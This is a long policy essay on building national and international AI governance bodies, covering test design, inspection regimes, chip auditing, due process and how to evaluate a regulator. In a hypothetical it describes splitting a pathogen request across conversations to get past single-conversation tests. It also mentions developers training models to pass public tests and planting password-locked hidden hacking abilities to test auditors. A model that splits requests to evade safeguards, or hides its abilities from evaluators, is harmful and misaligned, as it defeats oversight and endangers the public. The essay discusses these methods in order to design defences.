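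A developer wants a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. It could train the model to refuse the expected questions without removing the underlying knowledge, so someone who phrased the request differently might still get an answer. The body should draw each test at random from a large private pool and replace the questions after use. If a model refuses 99 percent of the public questions but only 80 percent of new ones on the same subject, its training probably covered the public questions better than the rest of the subject.

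Frequent changes can make rules hard to follow. If the body updated its tests for five kinds of risk every quarter, each on its own schedule, the tests would change 20 times a year, and a developer that spent six weeks testing a model would face two or three changes before it finished. Thomas notes that SEC commissioners already struggle to keep up with rule changes from the many bodies they supervise. An AI body should introduce ordinary changes on only four dates a year and publish a complete, numbered version of the annex each time. A model already in testing could finish under the old version unless an emergency rule applied.

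Finally, the research may be wrong. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. If a rule had applied to any model with a horizon above four hours, this correction might have moved a model from 4.5 hours to 3.6, and the rule would no longer have covered it. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that counting the people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which would put the same model back above four hours.

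Such errors are a reason not to base a heavy obligation on one number from one team. The annex should list the findings behind each rule, and if a later study overturns one of them, the body should have 30 days to say whether the rule still stands. The annex should also state how uncertain each measurement is and require more tests for models near the threshold, rather than classifying them by tiny differences.

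### One finding, from report to rule

Suppose the Authority from the model mandate has a test in which novices try to get pathogen instructions in a single conversation. One model passes with no successes in 600 attempts. A university team then splits the request into ten harmless-looking questions, asks each in a new conversation and combines the answers by hand. The team gets usable instructions in 9 of 300 attempts, six times the permitted rate.

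| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The team sends its finding to the Authority |
| March 3 | The Authority starts a review and warns all frontier developers in confidence |
| March 15 | The Authority's testers finish repeating the experiment on three models |
| March 17 | The panel gives its advice, and the director signs an emergency rule that lapses on June 15 |
| April 2 | The Authority proposes a permanent change to the annex and asks for comments |
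| May 3 | The comment period ends |
| May 21 | The panel publishes its report |
| June 1 | The Authority adopts the permanent rule and publishes its reasons |
| June 15 | The permanent rule replaces the emergency one |
| December 15 | The Authority reviews how the rule has worked |

The testers get usable instructions in 8 of 300 attempts on one model, 5 of 300 on another and none of 300 on the third. Five successes are unlikely to be bad luck, since a model exactly at the threshold would produce five or more only about 2 percent of the time. The third model isn't cleared yet, because it still has to get through the full 600 attempts.

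Under the emergency rule, a new model must pass the old test as well as 600 attempts with split requests. Developers of models already on the market have 14 days to pass or to switch off help with biology. The published version says that the old test missed some attacks but doesn't describe how to carry them out.

During the comment period, one developer complains that running both tests adds a week to every release. The panel checks the results of 12 earlier models and finds that every model that failed the old test also fails the new one. The mandate requires the Authority to choose the safeguard that causes the least delay, so the permanent rule drops the old test and keeps the new one. This doesn't count as a loosening, because no model that used to fail would now pass.

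The emergency rule comes 16 days after the finding, when AI time horizons would have grown by about 11 percent. The permanent rule comes 106 days after the finding, when horizons would have nearly doubled.

By the December review, some developers have built monitors that connect a user's separate conversations and block requests split across them. The monitors work well in new tests, and developers ask for a shorter test for models that have them. That would loosen the rule, so the panel has to judge the risk first, and the Authority has until April 13, 2028 to decide. Even if the Authority agrees, open-weight models would still have to take the full test, because users could run them without the monitor.

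## Extend the body across borders

An emergency rule like the Authority's binds only developers that its country's courts can reach. If a developer abroad released the weights of a model that failed the new test, anyone could download it, and the Authority could do little except punish domestic companies that hosted it. Domestic developers would also complain, with some justification, that they had to run tests their foreign rivals skipped. To bring those rivals under similar rules, a government has to persuade the governments that have authority over them.

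### What changes when the members are states

A legislature can force a company to join a governance body, but a state has to agree to join, and it can usually withdraw later. In 2015 the United States helped negotiate a deal that limited Iran's nuclear program. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, although official reports showed that Iran was complying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

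It is also hard to punish a state that breaks a treaty. The International Court of Justice can hear disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its judgments. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto them. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives the example of Syria, whose privileges the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended in 2021 for breaking the treaty that bans such weapons. Russia supported Syria, and the Security Council took no stronger action. An AI treaty would be even harder to enforce, because the United States and China, which both have vetoes, are also home to many of the leading developers.

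States also guard military secrets more closely than companies guard commercial ones. Iran told the IAEA that answering some of the agency's questions would expose information about conventional weapons and missiles. An AI inspector would often hear the same objection, because a data center can train a medical model one month and a military model the next.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA is the main test of whether states will accept inspection of a dangerous technology. Its Statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help doesn't serve a military purpose.

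This double mandate resembles the one that Congress took away from the Atomic Energy Commission, but the case for it is stronger between states, because help with reactors and medical isotopes gives a government a reason to let inspectors in. But the inspectors work for an organisation that also promotes nuclear energy. An AI body could keep the incentive and reduce the conflict of interest by having a separate fund distribute the benefits, on condition that the inspectors report no breach.

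Under the Statute alone, the IAEA can inspect only projects it has assisted or activities that states ask it to check. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. Each of these states declares its nuclear material and related facilities, and for a long time inspectors mainly checked that the declared material was still where it should be.

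Iraq exploited this by running a secret nuclear weapons program, partly in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. Inspectors discovered the program only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN gave them much greater access. The review blames the inspection system more than the inspectors, who could check everything on Iraq's list without learning that the list was incomplete.

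The IAEA and its members then spent five years rethinking the system, as *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes. In 1997 they agreed on the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and more power to investigate undeclared sites. But each state decides whether to sign. Twenty years later, 148 states had signed and the protocol was in force for 129, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

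An international AI body should have the right to visit undeclared sites from its first day. States that have accepted narrow inspections have no duty to accept wider ones later, and those with something to hide will be the least likely to agree to them.

### What happened when inspectors caught Iran

When IAEA inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of some of the member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance, but it can't impose sanctions.

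In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA. The agency's Board formally found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The process took three and a half years, which would be far too slow for AI.

Iran failed to comply with most provisions of the six resolutions the Security Council adopted. Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal, under which Iran accepted tighter limits and wider inspection. Iran began to exceed those limits in July 2019, after the United States had left the deal and reimposed its own sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

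On June 12, 2025, the Board again found Iran in breach. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed. The IAEA has not been able to inspect the bombed sites, and it has carried out almost no inspections in Iran since the two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026. In September the Board voted to report the 2025 breach to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Russia and China, which can both veto Security Council resolutions, voted against.

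The inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken the rules, and later that it was keeping to the 2015 deal, so governments could negotiate over facts instead of rumors. But the effect of those findings depended on the great powers, and the United States, which had helped make the deal, withdrew from it.

### Auditing national regulators instead

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, takes a less intrusive approach. It audits national aviation regulators and leaves them to inspect airlines and manufacturers.

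In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a similar system for AI, called jurisdictional certification. An international body would check whether a country's laws and regulator met a common standard. Countries that passed would refuse to import products that relied on AI from countries that had failed, and they could also stop selling those countries advanced chips.

This avoids several of the difficulties between states. Foreign inspectors wouldn't need routine access to each company's models, so governments would worry less about exposing secrets. The penalty would also work without the Security Council, because each importing country would apply it under its own trade law.

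A regulator can look sound on paper and still miss a danger. The FAA was one of the most experienced aviation regulators in the world when it certified the 737 MAX, but Boeing had kept a simulator test from it, and an auditor reading the FAA's procedures would not have found that test. International auditors should therefore rerun a random sample of the regulator's own tests.

A refusal to certify a large country would also be hard to enforce. If the United States failed the audit, other countries would have to give up American AI products or ignore the result, and many would ignore it. Certification will work best on countries that need the others' markets more than the others need theirs.

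### Whether chips can take the place of uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is useful throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one use, and that a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, whereas software is easy to copy and hard to detect. They add that private companies lead the development of AI and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful where the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

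The NPT requires inspections only of members without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty on that pattern would require inspections of countries with weaker models but exempt those with the strongest.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) answers the point about uranium by noting that frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors can count. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses, and tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59.

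Auditors could also check chips without seeing what they compute. In one scheme Belfield describes, auditors send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run.

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden project. Auditors who check 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. But if those 1,000 chips are in a building the country never declared, the auditors have no chance, which is how Iraq escaped detection. The register should therefore track every advanced chip from the factory, so that the body can notice when 1,000 are missing.

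Belfield accepts that this approach would be much less useful if developers found ways to train frontier models with far less computing power or across many small sites. It also works better for monitoring training than for monitoring use, because a stolen model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, and a thief could easily hide those chips. Chip inspections are a good answer to the objection that AI gives inspectors nothing to count, but they can't replace tests of the models.

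Disagreement about the danger of AI may be narrowing. Wasil notes that the atomic bombs dropped in the Second World War had made the nuclear threat plain to everyone before states created the IAEA. AI has had no such event, but in September 2026 the leaders of some 20 countries jointly warned that AI systems had bypassed safeguards in tests and broken into real systems.

### Three designs for AI

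Belfield's plan has four parts, which could develop one after another. Each country would first regulate its own developers, requiring them to report large training runs, secure their models and submit to audits. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regulations. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies could pool their frontier training in one project run with private companies.

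The first three parts of this plan combine ICAO's method with the IAEA's. Each would do some good even if the next never came. But Belfield expects the process to take years or decades, and a country that learned to make its own advanced chips in the meantime could ignore the main penalty.

Other proposals would put the most dangerous work in one place. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only laboratory allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. Ian Hogarth, who has chaired Britain's AI safety institute, has suggested a similar "island" for research on superintelligence.

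A single laboratory would have no one to race against, so it could stop for six months to study a worrying result. As Wasil points out, though, its members would still need to detect secret projects elsewhere, so they would need inspections. A single laboratory also increases the reward for cheating, since a secret project would have only one competitor.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed version but warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that agreed to stop their own frontier training would get cheap access to the models and a share of the profits. Those that refused would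 lose all trade related to AI.

Whoever controls the only AGI could use it to control everyone else. Forethought would give the United States 52 percent of the votes because it thinks the country would not otherwise join. The United States could then win any ordinary vote alone and block any proposal. Releasing the model's weights, deploying the model or changing its basic aims would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

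Forethought would back up votes with physical and technical safeguards. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all of them. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These precautions are sensible, but the United States would host the other half of the data centers and could disconnect the switches or copy the weights while the model was running. Hackers could also shut the project down by gaining control of any one of the nine sets of switches.

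Another problem is that China would probably see a project with a 52 percent American vote as a way to make American dominance permanent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to lock in American dominance.

Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to the feasible alternatives, partly because it would restrain each country more than a purely American project would. This argument is fair if the United States government would otherwise build AGI alone. But if private companies would otherwise build it under regulation, an international project would concentrate power that is now divided among several developers. It would also repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, since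 the project would judge the safety of a model it had spent a fortune to build. Creating an international inspectorate first would be safer. If governments later set up a joint laboratory, the inspectorate should be separate from it and able to stop its work.

### The choices in order

An inspectorate can do little unless its members include countries with frontier developers or the companies that supply their chips. A small group could start sooner, perhaps under American leadership, as in Sam Altman's proposal for a US-led forum. But the founders should write terms that China could later accept without renegotiation, including the same inspections for every member. Otherwise American developers would keep saying they must hurry because their Chinese rivals are unrestrained.

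**How members vote.** Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes a trade-off between attracting members and making decisions easily. States join more readily when every member has a veto, but the organisation then struggles to decide anything. Majority voting is quicker, but states fear being outvoted. Giving powerful states extra votes attracts them but puts off weaker ones. Forethought calls the overview a rough note that draws on conversations with language models, so it is a weak source for details, but the trade-off is plausible.

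The IAEA has found a reasonable compromise. Its Board reserves places for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, but each Board member has one vote and most decisions need only a simple majority. These rules allowed the Board to report Iran in 2026 over the objections of Russia and China. An AI body could copy them and bar the accused state from voting on its own case. The chief inspector should be able to order ordinary inspections without a vote, and only a two-thirds vote should be able to stop one.

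Inspectors should check the location of advanced chips, the work of national regulators and a sample of the strongest models, including unreleased ones. They also need to reach suspicious sites quickly. The OPCW can begin a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice. Nobody can move a large data center in that time, but an operator could delete the records of a training run in minutes. The treaty should therefore require operators to send encrypted copies to a second country during the run.

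**What members gain.** Countries with frontier developers gain assurance that their rivals are not cheating. Other countries need a different reason to join, such as access to advanced chips, affordable use of the best models or help testing the models their citizens use. The treaty should guarantee these benefits to every member that passes inspection, so that a powerful supplier can't withhold them in an unrelated trade dispute.

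The members should agree in advance on the penalties for a breach and make them automatic. The 2015 Iran deal did this with a mechanism called "snapback". If a party complained of a serious violation, the earlier UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. France, Germany and Britain used snapback in August 2025. An AI treaty could likewise stop chip exports to a country 30 days after it was found in breach, unless two thirds of the members voted to continue them.

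Snapback restored the sanctions on Iran but did not bring back the inspectors, and a halt to chip exports would do little to a country that makes its own chips. Some of the work Hatz reviews suggests that threatening to attack data centers could deter a country from trying to dominate through AI. The attacks on Iran are a reason not to rely on that threat, because they left the IAEA knowing less about Iran's nuclear program than before.

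The treaty also needs rules for members that leave. It could require a year's notice, with inspections continuing until the withdrawal takes effect. A state that wanted to start a forbidden project would then have to give a year's warning or risk being caught.

### What states had done by December 2026

Governments launched several initiatives in the second half of 2026. None of them had yet created an inspectorate.

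| Initiative | Who took part | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | 29 countries, including China and Russia | None among its listed functions |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 21 countries and the European Commission | Asks UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification |
| Paris Declaration, November | Nine governments and nine companies | None, though developers promise some support for independent evaluation |
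| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Britain, which wants the G20 to agree to it in 2027 | Independent experts would check developers, by means not yet settled |

China led the creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be headquartered in Shanghai. Its founders include Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

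Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed WAICO's founding agreement. WAICO is meant to help members build their AI industries, coordinate technical standards and share good practice, all for civilian AI only. Its Council will try to reach consensus and, if it can't, will decide by a two-thirds vote. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and with three members, two would be enough for a quorum. WAICO may accept money from companies if the Council approves, which could make it dependent on developers.

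WAICO is better at attracting members than at restraining them. China has pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A government that thinks an American-led body would only restrict its access to chips may well prefer WAICO.

The September statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), goes further and calls for compulsory testing before deployment. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Twenty countries had signed by September 21, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 a day later. Neither the United States nor China had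 signed, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes.

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the call and the WAICO agreement, which suggests that the world has not split into two closed camps. Countries that signed both could help find terms that each side would accept.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. It commits developers to having mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed although the US government did not, which shows that a company can accept an international commitment before its own government does. But the declaration sets no penalties, and developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate".

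On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), countries would agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that developers must report incidents quickly. Independent experts would check how developers manage risk, and governments would keep bad actors from getting AI. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's expertise.

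The G20's advantage is that it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations don't bind anyone. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles.

Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would do better to work on both at once. A national law would give the British regulator powers that other countries could copy and an international body could certify, and the law would still be in place if the talks failed.

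## Limit the body's own power and review its effects

A regulator that can halt a company's main product overnight, read its secret records and change the tests it must pass can do a lot of damage. In 2026 President Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development (Austin, 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*). He later put the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating several of the developers, on a task force that manages relations with them. Legislators should expect some future government to want to use an AI regulator in the same way, and should limit the regulator's powers from the start.

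### Reasons, a hearing and an appeal

EU law offers a good starting point. *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an article of the EU's regulation on product checks, requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a decision and tell the company how and by when it can challenge it. The company must also have a chance to be heard before the authority acts. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives developers of general-purpose models the same rights.

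If the body calls a model unsafe without giving exact grounds, the developer can't fix the problem or dispute the finding. But if it reports that testers got pathogen instructions from the model in 6 of 200 attempts, the developer can write a better filter or show that the instructions wouldn't work.

The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the EU to send a developer the preliminary findings and hear its answer before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The power to increase a fine is worth copying, because it makes an appeal risky for a company that only wants to delay the fine.

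Appeals can take years. FINRA filed its complaint against Alpine Securities in 2019, and a hearing panel ruled in March 2022. In April 2023, while Alpine was still appealing, FINRA concluded that the firm had broken a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times by charging customers over $4 million in unreasonable fees, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. FINRA then tried to expel the firm through a fast process, but an appeals court stopped it. FINRA has since changed its rules so that the SEC reviews such expulsions before they take effect.

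An AI body's stop orders should take effect at once and stay in force during an appeal, but a tribunal should have to rule within 30 days. The tribunal could consist of a judge and two technical experts and have the power to order a new test. Permanent exclusion should wait for the tribunal's ruling, because a company might not recover if it were excluded by mistake. The stop order would protect the public in the meantime.

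### Separate the investigators from the judges

An investigator who has spent six months building a case will find it hard to judge it fairly. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, reproduced by the National Archives, bars an agency's investigators and prosecutors from helping to decide their own cases and from supervising the official who hears the evidence.

The exceptions could cover much of an AI body's work. The rule does not apply to decisions that rest solely on inspections or tests, and the ban on investigators helping to decide does not apply to applications for initial licenses. A court might allow the body to block a release after a failed test without separating its investigators from its decision-makers. The requirement might not apply to a private SRO either. In 2026 the judge who dismissed Alpine's lawsuit rejected its claim that FINRA had violated due process by both bringing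 and deciding cases. Legislators should therefore write the separation into the AI body's own statute.

The tribunal need not make every decision. When a new model fails a test, nobody is accusing the developer of breaking the law, and the developer can fix the model and try again. The director can reasonably rely on the testers' advice then, especially with only 14 days to decide. Fines, punitive suspensions and exclusion do involve an accusation, so the tribunal should decide those.

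Separation can also break down by accident. Support staff in the SEC's enforcement division were able to open memos from the lawyers who advised the commissioners on how to decide cases. In June, the SEC (2023) reported that the staff had opened memos about 28 pending cases and general memos covering 61 more. Its review team interviewed more than 250 people and found no evidence that this had affected the division's work on the 28 cases. The SEC still dropped 42 cases linked to the problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Mix-Up Leads It to Drop Cases Tied to KPMG Cheating, Cochran* (2023). An AI body should keep the two groups' files on separate systems and have an outsider check the access logs every year.

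### What to publish, and who speaks for the public

The strong mandate clause already requires the body to publish its reasons, and it should also publish the test results and any dissent. The law should list every permitted exception, such as details that would help an attacker, trade secrets and intelligence material. The body should label each deletion with the exception that permits it and the date the deletion ends, and a judge with a security clearance should be able to overrule the deletion.

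Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, urge AI companies to create independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. In Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, they criticise the trust that helps govern Anthropic because its governing agreement is secret and shareholders can override its decisions. They are recommending something close to their own institution, but the advice is sound because outsiders can check a ruling on one model much more easily than a general promise to be careful.

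Some of the body's most important questions, such as how much risk to accept, are not technical. Austin reports that Altman has said "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. People can reasonably agree or disagree with him, but an AI company's chief executive has no special authority to decide. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament.

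Officials may also misjudge what the public would accept. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, held public meetings with patients. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) reports that these meetings revealed a clear gap between how patients and the agency weighed risks against benefits.

Polls are a poor way to close such a gap. Austin cites one in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but it doesn't show how much delay people would accept for a given gain in safety. A panel of perhaps 50 citizens, chosen by lot and given expert help for several months, could answer that question before legislators set the limit on catastrophic risk.

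An essay in Just Security proposes a wider network of oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic labs and "user councils". A company would find it harder to win over all of these than a single board. But a council that can't demand documents can only comment on what others choose to publish, so the public members of the AI body's own board should be able to read all its files.

### Activity is not effect

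A governance body might run 400 tests and issue 30 rules in a year without making anyone safer. Reviewers can judge its effect by weighing the safe models it delayed against the incidents it prevented and the dangers it caught that developers would have missed.

Official reviews tend to concentrate on regulators' activity because it is easier to count than results. As the AI Act stood before its amendment in July 2026, *Article 112* required the European Commission to report regularly, with specific attention to regulators' resources, the fines they impose, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. None of these shows whether anyone caught a dangerous model. The Commission must also evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, but the office is part of the Commission, so the Commission would be evaluating itself. Academic comparisons have a similar gap. Prabhakar and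 colleagues state that their framework scores policies as written and does not estimate how well they are enforced.

The body's effect on catastrophes is especially hard to measure because they are rare. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year without the body and 1 percent with it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is then about 82 percent without the body and 90 percent with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the body works, because that outcome is only about 1.1 times as likely with the body as without it. It would take nearly 300 years without a catastrophe for that ratio to reach 20.

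### What drug approval shows about the two errors

Drug regulation provides better data on wrong approvals and wrong rejections than frontier model regulation does, because far more drugs come up for approval and many patients take them.

Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Montazerhodjat and Lo asked whether that figure minimises harm to patients. Leaving out harm during the trial itself, which they also count, their calculation has this form:

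> Expected harm = (chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it anyway × harm from approving it) + (chance the drug works × chance of rejecting it anyway × harm from rejecting it)

A looser standard raises the chance of approving a useless drug but lowers the chance of rejecting a good one. Montazerhodjat and Lo used data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States to estimate the harm from each kind of error, and found the standard with the lowest total harm.

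| Disease | Chance of approving a useless drug that minimises expected harm |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5 percent standard is thus much too strict for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose by trying a drug that may fail. For prostate cancer, it is about twice as loose as it should be. The exact figures depend on how one values the harms, and at least one of the two researchers disclosed a potentially relevant financial interest. The general result, that one standard can be too strict for some products and too loose for others, is more secure.

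From 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and set the agency deadlines. Average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, attributes about two thirds of that fall to the new laws, which means they got new drugs to patients between six and seven months sooner.

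Some of that speed may have reduced safety. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard led a study of 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 it approved within two months of a deadline, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Only about 20 drugs had such problems, and those approved near a deadline may have taken longer because they were harder to judge. But the gap is large enough to suggest that some reviewers rushed.

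People notice the harm from a bad approval more than the harm from a delay. When a drug injures a patient, the patient can be identified and may sue, and journalists can ask who approved the drug. But if a cancer patient dies while the FDA is still reviewing a drug that would have helped, the death is recorded as a cancer death. Drug reviewers therefore have the same reason to delay as nuclear regulators. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, by Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), points out that the FDA demands strict evidence from drug companies but that there was no generally accepted method for evaluating the agency's own record.

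An AI body could use this kind of calculation for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, where it can collect data. It shouldn't use the calculation to decide how much catastrophic risk to allow, because nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The body should also publish a yearly list of the models it delayed, with the length of each delay and an outside estimate of what users lost.

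### Evidence an AI body can collect

The most direct way to measure whether the body catches dangers is to plant some in the models it tests. An outside team could secretly alter 30 copies of a model, for example by training them to hide their hacking ability until someone enters a password, and send them to the body's testers mixed with 30 unaltered copies. If the testers caught 24 of the altered copies, their true detection rate would probably be between 61 and 92 percent. If they also flagged six of the unaltered copies, a fifth of their 30 alarms would be false. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because real dangers may be stranger than anything the outside team thinks of.

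When outsiders repeat a random sample of the body's tests, the sample should include tests of models it blocked. If they recheck only approved models, they can find dangers the body missed but not safe models it blocked.

A rise in near-miss reports may only mean that developers have become more honest, so recording who noticed each problem first is more useful than counting reports. If inspectors found 5 of a year's 40 near misses, developers reported 25, and journalists or victims uncovered 10, then a quarter of the problems escaped both the body and the companies.

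Comparing accident rates across jurisdictions is hard because people in different places use the same models. If New York's law makes a model safer, Californians benefit too, and the two states' accident rates stay close together. Researchers can still compare how long each jurisdiction waits for a new model. From 2028 they could also compare what Illinois's auditors find at a company with what that company told California. If the auditors keep finding serious problems that the company didn't report, that would be good evidence that audits add useful information.

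### When a certificate makes people less safe

An accurate certificate can still do harm if it leads others to stop testing. Suppose hospitals test AI models themselves and catch 70 percent of dangerous flaws, so 30 percent reach patients. A new governance body then starts certifying models, and its tests catch 60 percent. If the hospitals keep testing, and the two sets of tests are independent, only 12 percent of flaws get past both. If the hospitals stop testing because the models now have certificates, 40 percent reach patients, which is more than before the body existed.

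Legislators can relax in the same way. For example, they might drop a bill on AI in hospitals even though the authority has never tested a model for medical errors.

To reduce this danger, each certificate should name the model version, the tests it passed and the main risks that nobody tested. It should expire when the developer substantially changes the model. Certification should not protect developers from lawsuits, because they would then have less reason to look for further flaws. The body should also ask major users every year whether they have dropped any checks of their own, and give legislators a list of the dangers it can't yet test for.

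### Renewal, reform and closure

The body's strongest powers should lapse after perhaps six years unless the legislature renews them. These include the powers to exclude a company, write binding rules and order a slowdown. Incident reporting and inspections should continue without an expiry date, because legislators need the information to decide what to do next.

Congress periodically renews the FDA's power to collect fees, and it has linked renewal to meeting deadlines. That gave the agency a strong reason to decide quickly but no equally strong reason to decide correctly. An AI body's renewal should depend on evidence about both kinds of error. A national audit office should publish that evidence a year before the renewal vote.

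Opponents of regulation could use an expiry date to get rid of a body that works. They need a majority to abolish a regulator, but when its powers are about to lapse, they only have to block the vote to renew them, which a minority in the US Senate can often do. A developer with billions at stake would gladly pay for a campaign to block that vote.

This is a serious objection, but the law can answer much of it by guaranteeing a simple-majority vote on renewal by a fixed date. If the legislature still fails to vote, the powers should continue for one more year. Existing stop orders should last a year longer than the powers, because otherwise every model the body had blocked would become legal to release as soon as the powers expired. Where legislators can't guarantee a vote, they should require a public review but set no expiry date for the powers, as in the AI Act. This might let a bad regulator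 survive longer, but it would prevent legislative deadlock from abolishing a good one.

Some problems can't wait six years, so the law should also set grounds for earlier action:

| What the evidence shows | What should happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The body misses more than a third of planted faults two years running | It stops issuing certificates until it passes a new trial | The audit office, under a rule in the statute |
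| Outside tests show that a third of its blocks were mistaken | It must replace the faulty tests and publish a plan for reform | The supervising agency, or the legislature if the body is itself an agency |
| It uses a power to punish criticism or favor a company | It loses that power, and those responsible lose their jobs | A court suspends the power, and the legislature decides whether to restore it |
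| For five years it finds almost nothing that developers or other regulators had missed | It closes | The legislature, after a public hearing |

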